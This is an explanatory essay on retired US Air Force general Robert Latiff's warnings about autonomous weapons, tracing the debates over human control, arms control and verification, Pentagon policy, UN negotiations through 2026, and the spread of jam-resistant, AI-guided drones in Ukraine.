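# Robert Latiff's warnings about autonomous weapons, from "Future War" (2017) to 2026

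## Robert Latiff and what he warned of in "Future War"

Robert H. Latiff is a retired US Air Force major general who has argued since 2013 that armed forces are giving machines the decision to kill while governments avoid asking whether they should. He set out his concerns for general readers in *Future War* (2017), a short book on the ethics of new military technology. The book covers robots, cyberattacks, gene editing and drugs for soldiers, but Latiff thinks artificial intelligence and autonomy raise the most questions.

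Latiff spent his career working on weapons and surveillance systems. His official biography, the U.S. Air Force's *Major General Robert H. Latiff*, lists a doctorate in materials science from the University of Notre Dame, service in an infantry platoon in West Germany and then command of an ordnance detachment. The University of Colorado's *Major General (Ret) Bob Latiff* describes the detachment as a tactical nuclear weapons unit. He moved to the Air Force in 1980, where he worked on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s missile-defence programme, and ran the programme for Joint STARS, a radar aircraft that tracks movement on the ground. He also commanded the centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, that warns of missile attacks on North America. His last posts were at the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency for US spy satellites. He retired on 1 November 2006, according to U.S.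 Air Force records, and went to work for a defence contractor. He told Harshaw, in *Nobody's Ready for the Killer Robot*, a Bloomberg interview of late 2017, that he had not heard anyone in either job ask whether they should be doing some of the research. According to Latiff (2022), in *Technology as a Challenge to Peace*, he began teaching an undergraduate course at Notre Dame on the ethics of emerging weapons in 2010, and wrote *Future War* from it in 2015 and 2016.

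### Who controls the weapon

Much of the debate is about a person's place in the steps leading to an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the attack after the weapon is released. Patrick McCloskey wrote a newspaper article on the subject with Latiff in 2013. In *Closer to the Robo-Rubicon* (2020), McCloskey observed that military speakers had already slid from saying "in the loop" to saying "on the loop".

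A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks human targets without further human action. Most military drones do not fit this definition. An opinion article in The New York Times (2015) distinguished drones from autonomous weapons on the grounds that a person pilots a drone from a distance and decides when it fires.

The US Defense Department uses a broader definition in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2012 version, as quoted in The New York Times' *The 'Killer Robots' Are Us* (2018), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". That covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of it, and it covers targets of any kind. It includes the Phalanx gun, which protects US ships and bases by automatically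 shooting down incoming rockets and mortars. Few people object to a machine that destroys rockets, but McCloskey points out that the same gun would also fire on an approaching jet with a pilot inside. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Tan notes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The same month, the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that a Senate committee had approved rules on the subject.

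Decision-support software, by contrast, proposes targets or actions to people, who formally decide. But a person who approves whatever appears on a screen may contribute very little to the decision, so human control can weaken without anyone building a lethal autonomous weapon.

### The 2013 article

In March 2013, Latiff and McCloskey published *With Drone Warfare, America Approaches The Robo-Rubicon* in the Wall Street Journal. Their central forecast was that robotic weapons would eventually make kill decisions "with no more than a veneer of human control" (quoted the same day in The Glittering Eye's *The Three Laws*). They called this a moral Rubicon, after the river that Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, making civil war inevitable.

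They expected three pressures to push armies across it. The first was cost, since personnel already took half the US defence budget, they wrote, and many robotic units cost a tenth as much as putting a soldier in the field. The second was speed, since a human mind cannot keep up with the streams of data that computers process at once. The third was the vulnerability of radio links. The United States had controlled the air in Iraq and Afghanistan, but against Iran, North Korea or China its operators would struggle to stay in contact with remote weapons, which would be "impossible to protect unless they are made autonomous".

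McCloskey later said that in Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, layers of lawyers and commanders had time to confer before a drone fired. An enemy able to shoot back would not allow that time, and he doubted that an operator could make separate kill decisions for dozens of drones at once.

Latiff and McCloskey argued in the article that a civilised society recognises even enemies as persons, and that the Geneva Conventions rest on this recognition. If robots rule warfare, they wrote, humans keep "less intrinsic worth than a toaster", which at least has spare parts. The article did not ask for a ban, and Notre Dame's Reilly Center announced it as a call for debate among the military, politicians and the public about the limits of research and deployment.

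One of the blog's readers answered that ground robots could still barely follow a set route without crashing, and that telling friends, enemies and civilians apart was far harder than driving. This was a fair description of the technology in 2013, but it disputes only how soon autonomous weapons would arrive and doesn't address the three pressures.

### The argument step by step

In *Future War* and the interviews around it, Latiff tied his warning to the just-war tradition, which goes back to Augustine and Thomas Aquinas. In that tradition, people judge a killing in war partly by asking whether the person who did it had the right intention and the authority, and whether he was protecting the innocent and avoiding needless suffering. Latiff told Harshaw that artificial intelligence and autonomy trouble him most because "humans are not involved", which leaves nobody to ask these questions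 about. McCloskey states the premise more fully, arguing that programmers can make a machine follow rules, but it is not a person and cannot make a moral decision, however well it behaves.

A defender of the weapons can reply that the commander who released the weapon had an intention and held authority. Latiff then needs a further premise, that the commander does not know whom the weapon will kill. This premise is weak for a torpedo fired at a warship that the crew has already identified. It is much stronger for weapons that search widely and for a long time, such as a machine that searches a district for hours and attacks whatever matches its programming, so the argument from intention applies most strongly to them.

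Latiff's concern about trust is more practical. He said he did not believe that anyone in the business could demonstrate that these systems do what they should. Better testing could in principle address this concern, though not the one about intention. George Lucas of the US Naval Academy, who rejects other parts of Latiff's case, agrees with him on the need for testing. In *From Future War to Future Peace*, Lucas (2022) asked for a rigorous review of AI-enhanced weapons over their whole life, to find their faults and settle who is responsible for them.

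Latiff argues that armed forces buy unproven systems because technology is seductive and even addictive, a theme that Publishers Weekly highlights in its review of *Future War* (2017). He writes that people are rushing "with reckless abandon" to put computers, robotics and artificial intelligence into civil and military life, according to a review excerpt circulated by his publisher, Knopf Doubleday. He cites the nuclear bomb as a precedent. Al Jundi's summary of *Future War*, written for readers of the Arabic edition, says he thinks the United States often develops a weapon just to have the newest technology and considers the consequences only afterwards.

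Few people outside the armed forces object. Latiff blames what he calls a "Public-Military Chasm," in which a small number of volunteers fight and most Americans bear almost none of the burden of war. Robots would widen the gap because, as the 2013 article argued, no family grieves when a drone is shot down, and politicians will welcome fewer antiwar protests.

Latiff also concludes from this that wars will become more likely as they become easier to fight, but the evidence is thin. Lucas calls the claim conjecture. He argues that wars have political and economic causes, and he can find no war that anyone fought because remotely piloted aircraft or precision-guided weapons existed. He thinks technology changes how savage a war is, sometimes for the better. Latiff largely conceded the point in his reply. He agreed that wars are fought for political reasons but kept a narrower claim, that leaders'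 unquestioning belief in new weapons contributes to their decisions to fight, which he admitted is hard to prove. Lucas accepts everything Latiff says about the public's indifference.

Latiff told Harshaw that the Pentagon had a "head-in-the-sand approach" to lethal autonomy. He said its 2012 policy always required a real human in the loop, "which was good", but that no implementing guidance had followed. He added that a recent report by the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, had made no recommendations on the subject.

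Latiff misdescribed the policy. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase McCloskey gives in his own essay, which is a looser standard than a human in the loop. Someone must exercise judgment over the use of force, but no one has to approve each attack. An official could argue that a commander had exercised appropriate judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the hour. The safeguard Latiff praised was therefore weaker than he thought, which gives him more reason for alarm, but it also means that a weapon without a human in the loop does not necessarily break the Pentagon's own rule. His complaint about guidance does not depend on this error. He repeated it in *Technology as a Challenge to Peace*, writing that the department publishes principles but has written no regulations or contract language that would bind the companies doing most of its research.

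### Soldiers and citizens

*Future War* covers more than the 2013 article. One of its six chapters is about the effects of future war on the soldier, and another is about society and the military. Latiff opens each part with an invented scene. In one, a young soldier has to take orders from a robot squad leader. In another, a soldier injects a drug to forget what he has seen in combat. Walker Mills, a Marine Corps officer, described these scenes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Future War* and thought them better than the first scene, which opens with a cyberattack on American power stations.

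Latiff worries that killing will become impersonal. Reviewing *Future War* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Captain Sean Thompson of the Air Force writes that Latiff fears soldiers who no longer face death themselves will be more willing to act unethically, and their leaders more willing to go to war. Combat would become a test of equipment at speeds no human can follow, and "death by algorithm" would be the soldier's final indignity. In a later newspaper article, quoted by Heather Zeiger in MercatorNet's *Can we trust killer robots and drones to act ethically*, Latiff called war "a deeply human activity" because it calls up fear, guilt and empathy as well as cruelty. He thinks distance from the battlefield can weaken the restraint that such feelings provide. He also cited an army chaplain who had served several tours in Iraq and believed that soldiers who understand the moral rules of war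 suffer less damage from it than those whose commanders talk only of costs and results.

Alongside this, Zeiger gives the account of a former British Reaper drone pilot, who said that flying a drone felt much like flying a jet and that he had refused to fire even when he had clearance. But he had been shot at in a real cockpit, and he doubted that someone without that experience would feel the same. His testimony suggests that distance doesn't always numb pilots emotionally, and it supports Latiff's view of what later operators may lack.

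Latiff's remedies are mostly civic. He wants Congress to replace the open-ended authorisation for war it passed in 2001. He also wants a smaller role for private military contractors, more science teaching and compulsory national service. He considers the press responsible for explaining military technology to the public, and complains of "a strong strain and long history of anti-intellectualism in American culture". Thompson found the closing chapters close to diatribe, and Mills noted that Latiff had not explained how to pay for his proposals. Latiff has preferred arms control to a ban on the weapons themselves.

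### Predictions that events can test

Latiff made most of his checkable predictions outside the book. The table separates his own words from other people's reports of them.

| Prediction | Date and source | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic weapons will make kill decisions under a veneer of human control | March 2013, Wall Street Journal | Latiff and McCloskey |
| Unreliable links will force unmanned weapons to become autonomous | March 2013, Wall Street Journal | Latiff and McCloskey |
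| Armies of robots will do most of the fighting, and humans will take part increasingly by remote control | August 2017, Publishers Weekly | The reviewer's paraphrase of the book |
| Lethal autonomy will arrive whether or not anyone admits it | Late 2017, Harshaw | Latiff in interview |
| Electronic warfare is the gravest worry among the new technologies | Late 2017, Harshaw | Latiff in interview |
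| The US technological lead will be short | Late 2017, Harshaw | Latiff in interview |
| Rogue states and armed groups will get some of the weapons | Late 2017, Harshaw | Latiff in interview |

Few of these predictions have dates. The 2013 article's are for two to three decades ahead, between 2033 and 2043. According to Kolcak, a doctoral student who reported on a talk Latiff gave at Southern Methodist University, Latiff said that artificial intelligence and robotic soldiers would very likely take over direct combat "in the near future". The prediction that autonomy "is going to sneak up on us" is also hard to test, because if nobody acknowledges a weapon as autonomous, the lack of an official announcement fits the prediction as well as an announcement would. A fair test has to be based on what the weapons do and who approves each attack.

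Latiff used "electronic warfare" to mean everything from jamming to pulses and microwave beams that damage circuits. He considered it more dangerous than autonomy because he was not sure the United States had any advantage in it. He treated it as a separate threat in the interview, but jamming is also the most obvious way to cut the link between a drone and its pilot. The 2013 article had already given bad links as a reason to make weapons autonomous, so the two statements together imply that heavy jamming should be followed by more autonomy.

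The remark about a short lead referred to the "third offset", the Pentagon's plan to regain its edge through robotics and autonomy. The United States had held its earlier leads, in nuclear weapons and then in precision-guided ones, for decades. Latiff judged that Russia and China were catching up too quickly for a new lead to last that long. He named North Korea and the Islamic State group (ISIS) in discussing the spread of the weapons.

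Latiff foresaw robots in large numbers and the spread of military technology but not, on the evidence so far, cheap disposable drones. The 2013 article predicts large numbers for reasons of cost, but it describes the machines as "advanced weapons systems". McCloskey's later example of a bargain was the Reaper, at about $14 million compared with $100 million for an F-35 fighter. In the book, Latiff writes that the "democratization of technology" has weakened the monopoly of advanced countries on the tools of war. Mills, a reviewer, doubted this and said it would be more believable of hobby-shop drones and homemade bombs, so the hobby-shop drone is Mills's example, not Latiff's. The closest thing in the book's opening scene is a private aircraft full of explosives that flies into a fuelled rocket at Cape Canaveral, which is a cheap weapon destroying an expensive target, but there is only one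 of it.

In Al Jundi's summary, Latiff also predicts that the world will no longer see two armies meet in bloody confrontation. Yet in the same summary he expects leaders to keep sending soldiers into traditional field battles, or at least to believe that they must. In the sentence Mills quotes, Latiff makes a milder claim, that tomorrow's wars will be "fought largely for political dominance with stealth and cunning". It would be unfair to judge him wrong from the summary alone.

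Reviewers have warned against reading *Future War* as a forecast. Thompson wrote that Latiff surveys moral dilemmas and does not go into how, where or with what weapons future wars will be fought. Khan, in the 2026 review essay *Book & Author*, found him less concerned with predicting battles than with how countries manage the consequences of their technology. This limits what we can conclude from any score. Most entries in the table test statements Latiff made in one newspaper article and one interview, so they should not count for or against the book. The book's main claim, that the United States adopts weapons faster than it thinks about them, is a judgment about institutions, and battlefield events can support or weaken it only indirectly.

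Mills assessed the book a year and a half after publication and thought that Latiff's imagined future had "fared relatively well". His evidence was mostly that politicians had shown how little they knew about technology in hearings with the heads of Facebook and Google. The only clear miss he noted was hypersonic weapons, which he said Latiff had failed to cover. However, Thompson lists long-range hypersonic vehicles among the weapons whose ethics the book discusses, and Latiff told Harshaw that Russia and China were closing the gap in that field.

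## Latiff's position beside its rivals, and how it has changed since 2017

Latiff opposed lethal autonomous weapons in 2017 but also opposed banning them, so he disagrees with both sides of the main dispute. Campaigners for a ban share his moral objection but think only a clear prohibition will work. Defenders of the weapons reject that objection because they expect machines to follow the laws of war better than frightened people do.

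### The case for a ban

The moral argument is that killing by machine violates human dignity. Latiff and McCloskey made this argument in 2013, though without asking for a ban. It does not depend on how often the machine makes mistakes; by this reasoning, even a machine that never hit a civilian would wrong the soldiers it killed.

McCloskey makes an exception for defensive weapons such as the Phalanx gun, because people have a right to defend themselves. This exception weakens his argument from dignity, since a pilot the gun kills has the same worth as anyone else. If self-defence can justify that death, dignity cannot be a reason to rule out every killing by machine.

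Campaigners also argue that governments must act early. In 2017 Elon Musk, Mustafa Suleyman and other technology leaders wrote to the United Nations urging a ban. In the letter, which Harshaw quotes, they warned that despots and terrorists would use the weapons on innocent people, that hackers could take them over, and that "once this Pandora's Box is opened, it will be hard to close". These campaigners want more than voluntary principles. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for a legally binding instrument with "a real-world impact".

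They have a precedent in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that covers different types of weapon in separate protocols. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), people often cite the protocol as a case where governments prohibited a weapon before anyone used it, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026. This counts against Latiff's statement to Harshaw that he doesn't think bans ever work. But autonomy is a capability that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, and the major powers probably want it much more than they wanted blinding lasers.

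Some of the campaigners' current proposals fall well short of a total ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) praises a draft for combining prohibitions with regulations. Such a treaty could allow a gun that shoots down rockets to stay in service. It would be closer to arms control than to the ban Latiff rejected in 2017.

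### The case for the weapons

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has worked on programming robots to obey international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies may fight. McCloskey, who describes and opposes this work, accepts that such a robot might one day tell a small combatant from a child. But he argues that an enemy could put masks on children to confuse the robot's face recognition, and that following a program is not a moral act. Better sensors might solve the problem of masks, but Arkin could not answer the moral objection through engineering.

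David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, makes a broader case in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2024). People in combat may be tired, hungry, stressed or bent on revenge. Software is not affected in these ways, so he thinks a well-designed system could apply the laws of war more consistently. Unmanned aircraft can usually stay over an area longer than crewed ones, which gives more time to be sure of a target. Greater accuracy also permits smaller explosive charges, or none. Deptula commanded the force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1998 and 1999, when Iraqi troops placed air-defence weapons near legally protected sites. He had his aircraft drop inert bombs, which destroyed weapons he could not lawfully have attacked with explosives.

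People chose the targets in the Iraqi example, so it is evidence for precision rather than autonomy. A drone with a remote pilot can also wait until the pilot is sure. Deptula cites no trial in which an autonomous weapon distinguished civilians from fighters better than soldiers did, and writes only that "it seems possible" to program machines to deal with ethical questions in combat. He also argues that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate because, by definition, they select targets. But a weapon that selected every adult man in a village would meet that definition and still be indiscriminate.

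Deptula's argument about the risks of regulation is stronger. He writes that Russia and China are developing these weapons, and he expects neither to respect humanitarian law. A treaty would therefore mainly restrain countries that were already careful, and could tempt an enemy with an advantage in autonomy to attack. He thinks large numbers of cheaper unmanned aircraft could make up for the shrinking US combat fleet and deter a major war. He accepts existing law, testing and shared international standards, but not new treaty limits.

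Deptula and McCloskey disagree about whether it matters who makes the decision, apart from how many people die. Evidence that machines kill fewer civilians would therefore support Deptula but would not affect McCloskey's argument.

### Arms control and the problem of inspecting software

Supporters of a ban once contacted Latiff, and he told them that their intention was right but their approach was wrong. He expected that developed nations would not join a ban and that forbidden work would continue in secret, where nobody could police it. He wanted the United States, Russia and China to agree on limits, inspect each other and try to contain the spread of the weapons.

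Harshaw pointed out to him that nuclear weapons need rare material and a large industrial base, while work on AI is easy to hide. Latiff called verification "the question of the day" and said he had no pithy answer. He cited the flights that the United States and Russia made over each other's territory, and suggested that inspectors would need to enter laboratories. Both countries have since left the treaty that allowed those flights, the United States in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

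Visits to laboratories would not solve the problem. An inspector can count missiles, and a country needs time to build more. But two drones can look identical even if only one waits for a person's approval before attacking, and an engineer could remove that requirement with a software update after the inspector has left. To detect this, inspectors would have to read the code, confirm that every drone in service runs it, and come back after each update. Few armies would show a rival that code, because it could reveal how to deceive the weapon.

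Governments have not agreed on when or how to check their own weapons after such changes, so they are a long way from letting rivals examine the software. In September 2026, the US and French delegates both listed the review of modified systems among the matters that still needed work, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

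Latiff told Harshaw that an arms-control agreement would be much easier to verify than a ban, but this is doubtful for software. If a treaty permits some autonomous weapons, inspectors must tell permitted code from forbidden code, whereas under a total ban any such weapon is a violation. The advantage of arms control is political, because a state allowed to keep some of its weapons has more reason to sign and to admit inspectors. Inspectors could also check limits on numbers, size and exports, which they can see, more easily than limits on code. This approach best fits Latiff's aim of slowing the spread of the weapons, though it would do little about drones that people build from commercial parts.

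### From weapons to the decision for war

Latiff's second book, *Future Peace*, came out on 1 March 2022, according to the Dakota Digital Academy, less than a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. He wrote it between 2018 and 2020. In a later essay, *Technology as a Challenge to Peace*, Latiff explains that *Future War* was mostly about justice in the conduct of war, and *Future Peace* mostly about justice in the decision to go to war. The second book also shifts its technological focus to AI in command systems and decision-support software.

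A person formally makes the decision when using this software, so Latiff's 2017 objection that humans are not involved does not apply. He worries instead that the person will decide badly. Modern forces connect their sensors, commanders and weapons in complex networks, which he thinks makes mistakes more likely and lets a conflict escalate quickly. He says leaders also feel "urges" towards war because of full arsenals, a fascination with super-weapons and poor education. His best example is the atomic bomb. The United States started the project out of fear that Germany would build one, and carried on after Germany surrendered. J. Robert Oppenheimer reportedly said that "the decision was implicit in the project" when interviewers asked him in 1964 whether anyone had seriously discussed not using the bomb.

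Latiff's evidence for the point about education is weaker. He cites studies from 1948 to 1958 that link low education with intolerance and extreme nationalism, but those studies measured people's attitudes, not governments' decisions to fight.

### Latiff's answers to four critics

Latiff's essay on *Future Peace* appeared in the philosophy journal *Existenz* as a reply to four critics. The issue is dated Spring 2022, but he refers to the current war in Gaza, so he cannot have finished it before October 2023.

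Gregory Reichberg objected that the book treated all AI as equally dangerous. Latiff called this a valid comment. He now distinguishes between systems that experts build using well-understood data, for example in logistics, and systems that learn from large and possibly biased collections of data. He considers the second kind easier to fool and more prone to error. He would judge the risks and benefits of each application separately.

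Reichberg also asked why countries should not ban AI in weapons. Latiff answered that a ban would be "neither feasible nor advisable", since the weapons are useful and could give the leading forces an advantage. He added that "under proper command and control, they have a role in warfare". In 2017 he had told Harshaw that he was "very much against lethal autonomy" and had rejected a ban because it would fail. His claim that a ban would be inadvisable even if feasible is new and brings him closer to Deptula.

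Latiff's essay does not prove that he has changed his mind about lethal autonomy. Reichberg's question was about AI in weapons generally, and a weapon can use AI while a person approves each attack. If that is what Latiff means by proper command and control, his position has not changed. If he means that a commander sets limits and then releases the weapon, he has accepted what he opposed in 2017. He does not say which he means. He has softened his position, but he neither announces a reversal nor repeats his opposition to lethal autonomy anywhere in the essay.

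His preferred remedy has changed more clearly. He still wants arms-control talks, but he puts more weight on strict American rules for research, contracts, testing and use. These rules partly avoid the verification problem, since the Pentagon can demand to see software that it pays for. They would not directly restrain Russia or China, and Patrick Bratton asked whether American restraint would be enough. Latiff agreed that it would not bring peace by itself, but replied that other countries often follow the American lead, and that American aggressiveness and investment in new weapons often prompt them to do the same.

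Ryan Jenkins questioned how the book's many concerns fit together and discussed its claim about cheap war. Latiff replied that he still believes war becomes more likely as it becomes cheaper. This is hard to reconcile with his answer to George Lucas, in which he denied meaning that technology causes more wars. Latiff himself says that robots make fighting cheap, so if cheaper wars are more likely, technology does contribute to their frequency. He could reconcile the two answers by saying that technology removes a restraint on leaders who already have political reasons to fight, but he does not make this argument explicitly.

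Latiff cites Vladimir Putin as evidence that faith in weapons influences such leaders. Putin boasted of a series of new missiles in the months before the invasion of Ukraine, though Latiff says only that this faith may have affected his decision. Latiff agrees with Lucas that technology caused neither the war in Ukraine nor the one in Gaza, but thinks it played a part in both. He says Russia may have overrated its technical abilities, and Israel's trust in its technology may have given it "a false sense of invulnerability". Both remarks are about overconfidence before the fighting. He does not discuss the drones over Ukraine or the targeting software in Gaza, so the essay does not show how he would judge his own predictions.

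We found little commentary by Latiff from 2024 to 2026. The University of Colorado lists him as a speaker at its 2026 Conference on World Affairs, but the page gives only a biography. The *Existenz* essay, now about three years old, is therefore the best available guide to his later views.

### US policy since 2023

The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023. The passages Deptula quotes keep the central standard of appropriate human judgment, so a person still does not have to approve each attack. The revision also changed "a human operator" to "an operator" in the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon.

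Deptula thinks this policy should reassure critics because it gives instructions and responsibilities to offices across the department. He also points to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and its 2022 strategy for responsible AI. Latiff finished his essay after the revision but does not mention it, citing documents from 2021 and 2022 instead. His complaint about missing guidance is too sweeping if he means that officials have no instructions, but it is more convincing about contractors. He writes, "If it is not in the contract, words are meaningless," and nothing Deptula quotes would put the policy into a contract.

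Latiff contrasts this with European rules, which he calls specific and enforceable. If he means the European Union's AI Act, the comparison doesn't support his argument, because that law exempts military systems.

Others who accept the directive also find it incomplete. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an article on a website of the Pentagon's National Defense University, treats the 2023 revision as current policy and calls it good and necessary, but insufficient given recent progress in AI. The rules on autonomous weapons that a Senate committee approved in July 2026 could change this, although a committee vote does not make them law.

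Abroad, the United States has favoured voluntary commitments. The Cipher Brief's *Former Top NATO Commander Warns of Drone Swarm Threat* lists 53 signatories to the November 2023 political declaration on military AI. Such a declaration has no inspectors and is not legally binding, so it lacks what Latiff wanted from arms control.

### The UN text and the review conference

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on what an agreement about lethal autonomous weapons might contain. A group of government experts adopted the resulting text by consensus on 4 September 2026. In a Reuters report that March, Le Poidevin (2026) had described the text under discussion as non-binding. Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript, that it joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations.

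The text covers lethal weapons that identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. 日本時事新聞 reports that it excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the timing. It therefore probably does not cover a drone that steers itself over the last stretch to a target its pilot has just chosen. Under the text, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and duration of use, and be able to switch them off where feasible. The text also calls for precautions against people relying too much on a machine's judgement, and states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

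Each state would apply most of these measures to its own weapons. The ICRC complained that the experts had mainly restated general principles of humanitarian law and failed to agree on prohibitions. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, with important paragraphs deleted. In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots accuses the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

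On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the convention's members to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The United States had not opposed a milder resolution in December 2023, which asked the secretary-general to collect countries' views.

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted a draft protocol within a year. The United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians, as Deptula also argues. It proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through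 the week.

The conference works by consensus, so those 98 states could not outvote the rest. Overnight talks ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the experts are to meet for ten days a year to draft an instrument, and to recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

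Latiff's forecast that developed nations would stay out of a ban has held for the largest military powers, though Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand are among the countries pressing for a treaty. Those military powers have given no sign that they would accept his alternative either, and a government that refuses to negotiate binding rules is unlikely to let foreign inspectors read the code in its weapons. The experts next meet on 1 March 2027, and any one country can still block a recommendation for a binding protocol.

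## Ukraine: whether machines have begun to choose whom to kill

Drones that steer themselves to a target a pilot has just chosen are now common over Ukraine, mainly because both armies jam each other's radio links. The UN text probably leaves out drones of this kind. A few drones have gone further and searched for targets by themselves.

### From jamming to autonomy

Ukraine relies heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video from an onboard camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, and jammers drown them out with a stronger signal on the same frequencies. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300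 metres. Pilots therefore often lose contact with a drone just before it strikes. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

Terminal guidance avoids this problem. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and locks on to it. A small onboard computer then tracks the target and steers the drone into it. In combat the software now recognises targets about a kilometre away on average, up from 300 metres, so the pilot can lock on from outside the range of a portable jammer. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a camera and computer for this purpose that cost $50 to $100.

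A drone with terminal guidance is not a lethal autonomous weapon, because the pilot still chooses the target. But if jamming cuts the link after the pilot has locked on, nobody can call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover a kilometre, and in that time a soldier may surrender or a civilian may come near.

Finding a target is harder than following one. The Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, has basic software that follows a moving object because it stands out from its background. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the software cannot tell what kind of object it is following. To search for targets, a drone also needs a neural network trained on pictures of the things it should attack, and a computer able to run it. The camera and steering software can stay the same, but the network picks the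 target instead of the pilot. The Fourth Law, a drone autonomy company, plans to take this step. It hopes that pilots will eventually just launch a drone and mark a point on a map, and that the drone will do the rest in radio silence.

The Russian V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for mobile-phone networks. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system, so they had no communication link to jam. They navigated with onboard sensors and ran a neural network on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer designed for robots. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system.

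Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence minister on electronic warfare, says in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that it is a matter of time before Russia's long-range Shahed drones, too, identify targets with neural networks. He also thinks jamming will eventually make satellite navigation impossible across Russia. Ukraine's own long-range drones would then need another way to find their targets.

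In Ukraine, electronic warfare has driven the use of autonomy, as Latiff's 2013 article with McCloskey implied it would. Both developments worried Latiff. But the article was wrong that autonomy is the only way to protect a remote weapon. Pilots around Kharkiv already control drones through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can affect. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Russia is testing a Molniya drone with such a cable. The cable's weight reduces how much explosive a drone can carry and how long it can fly, so armies that want range and a large warhead still have a reason to choose autonomous software.

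### Casualties and hit rates

Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, estimated in January 2026 that drones cause 70 to 80% of deaths and injuries on both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Ukraine gives a higher figure, attributing 96% of the 35,351 Russian casualties it counted in March 2026 to drones, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia suffers ‘record’ soldier casualties as Ukraine ups drone production* (2026). Ukraine's defence minister said the country had video of every strike. A count based on video probably overstates the drones' share, because drones film their own attacks, so the Latvian estimate is safer.

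Euromaidan Press (2026) puts Russia's FPV launches in June at 301,000 and Ukraine's at about 50% more. These figures show how far drones have displaced guns and artillery, but they do not separate drones with pilots from those without, so they cannot show whether people or machines chose the targets.

CSIS reports that AI guidance raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%, the best-known figures on the subject. People in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures in interviews from around 2024, but some of the companies sell the software, and nobody appears to have run a controlled trial. Highly skilled pilots already succeeded 30–50% of the time without AI guidance, so beginners gain the most. An attack counts as successful if it hits the target anywhere, even where the damage would not destroy it.

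Even a much smaller improvement would appeal to an army that had been using eight or nine drones per target and could now use one or two. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, out of nearly two million built that year. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI terminal guidance spread widely among short-range FPV drones in 2025. In 2026 it reached the fixed-wing drones that attack Russian supply convoys far behind the front.

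### The 2024 test

In June 2026 New Scientist published a Ukrainian drone maker's account of a test two years earlier in which autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers. Some outlets called these the first autonomous killings of people, though an earlier case is disputed. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones were among the weapons used against retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and that these drones could attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had operated without that link or had killed anyone.

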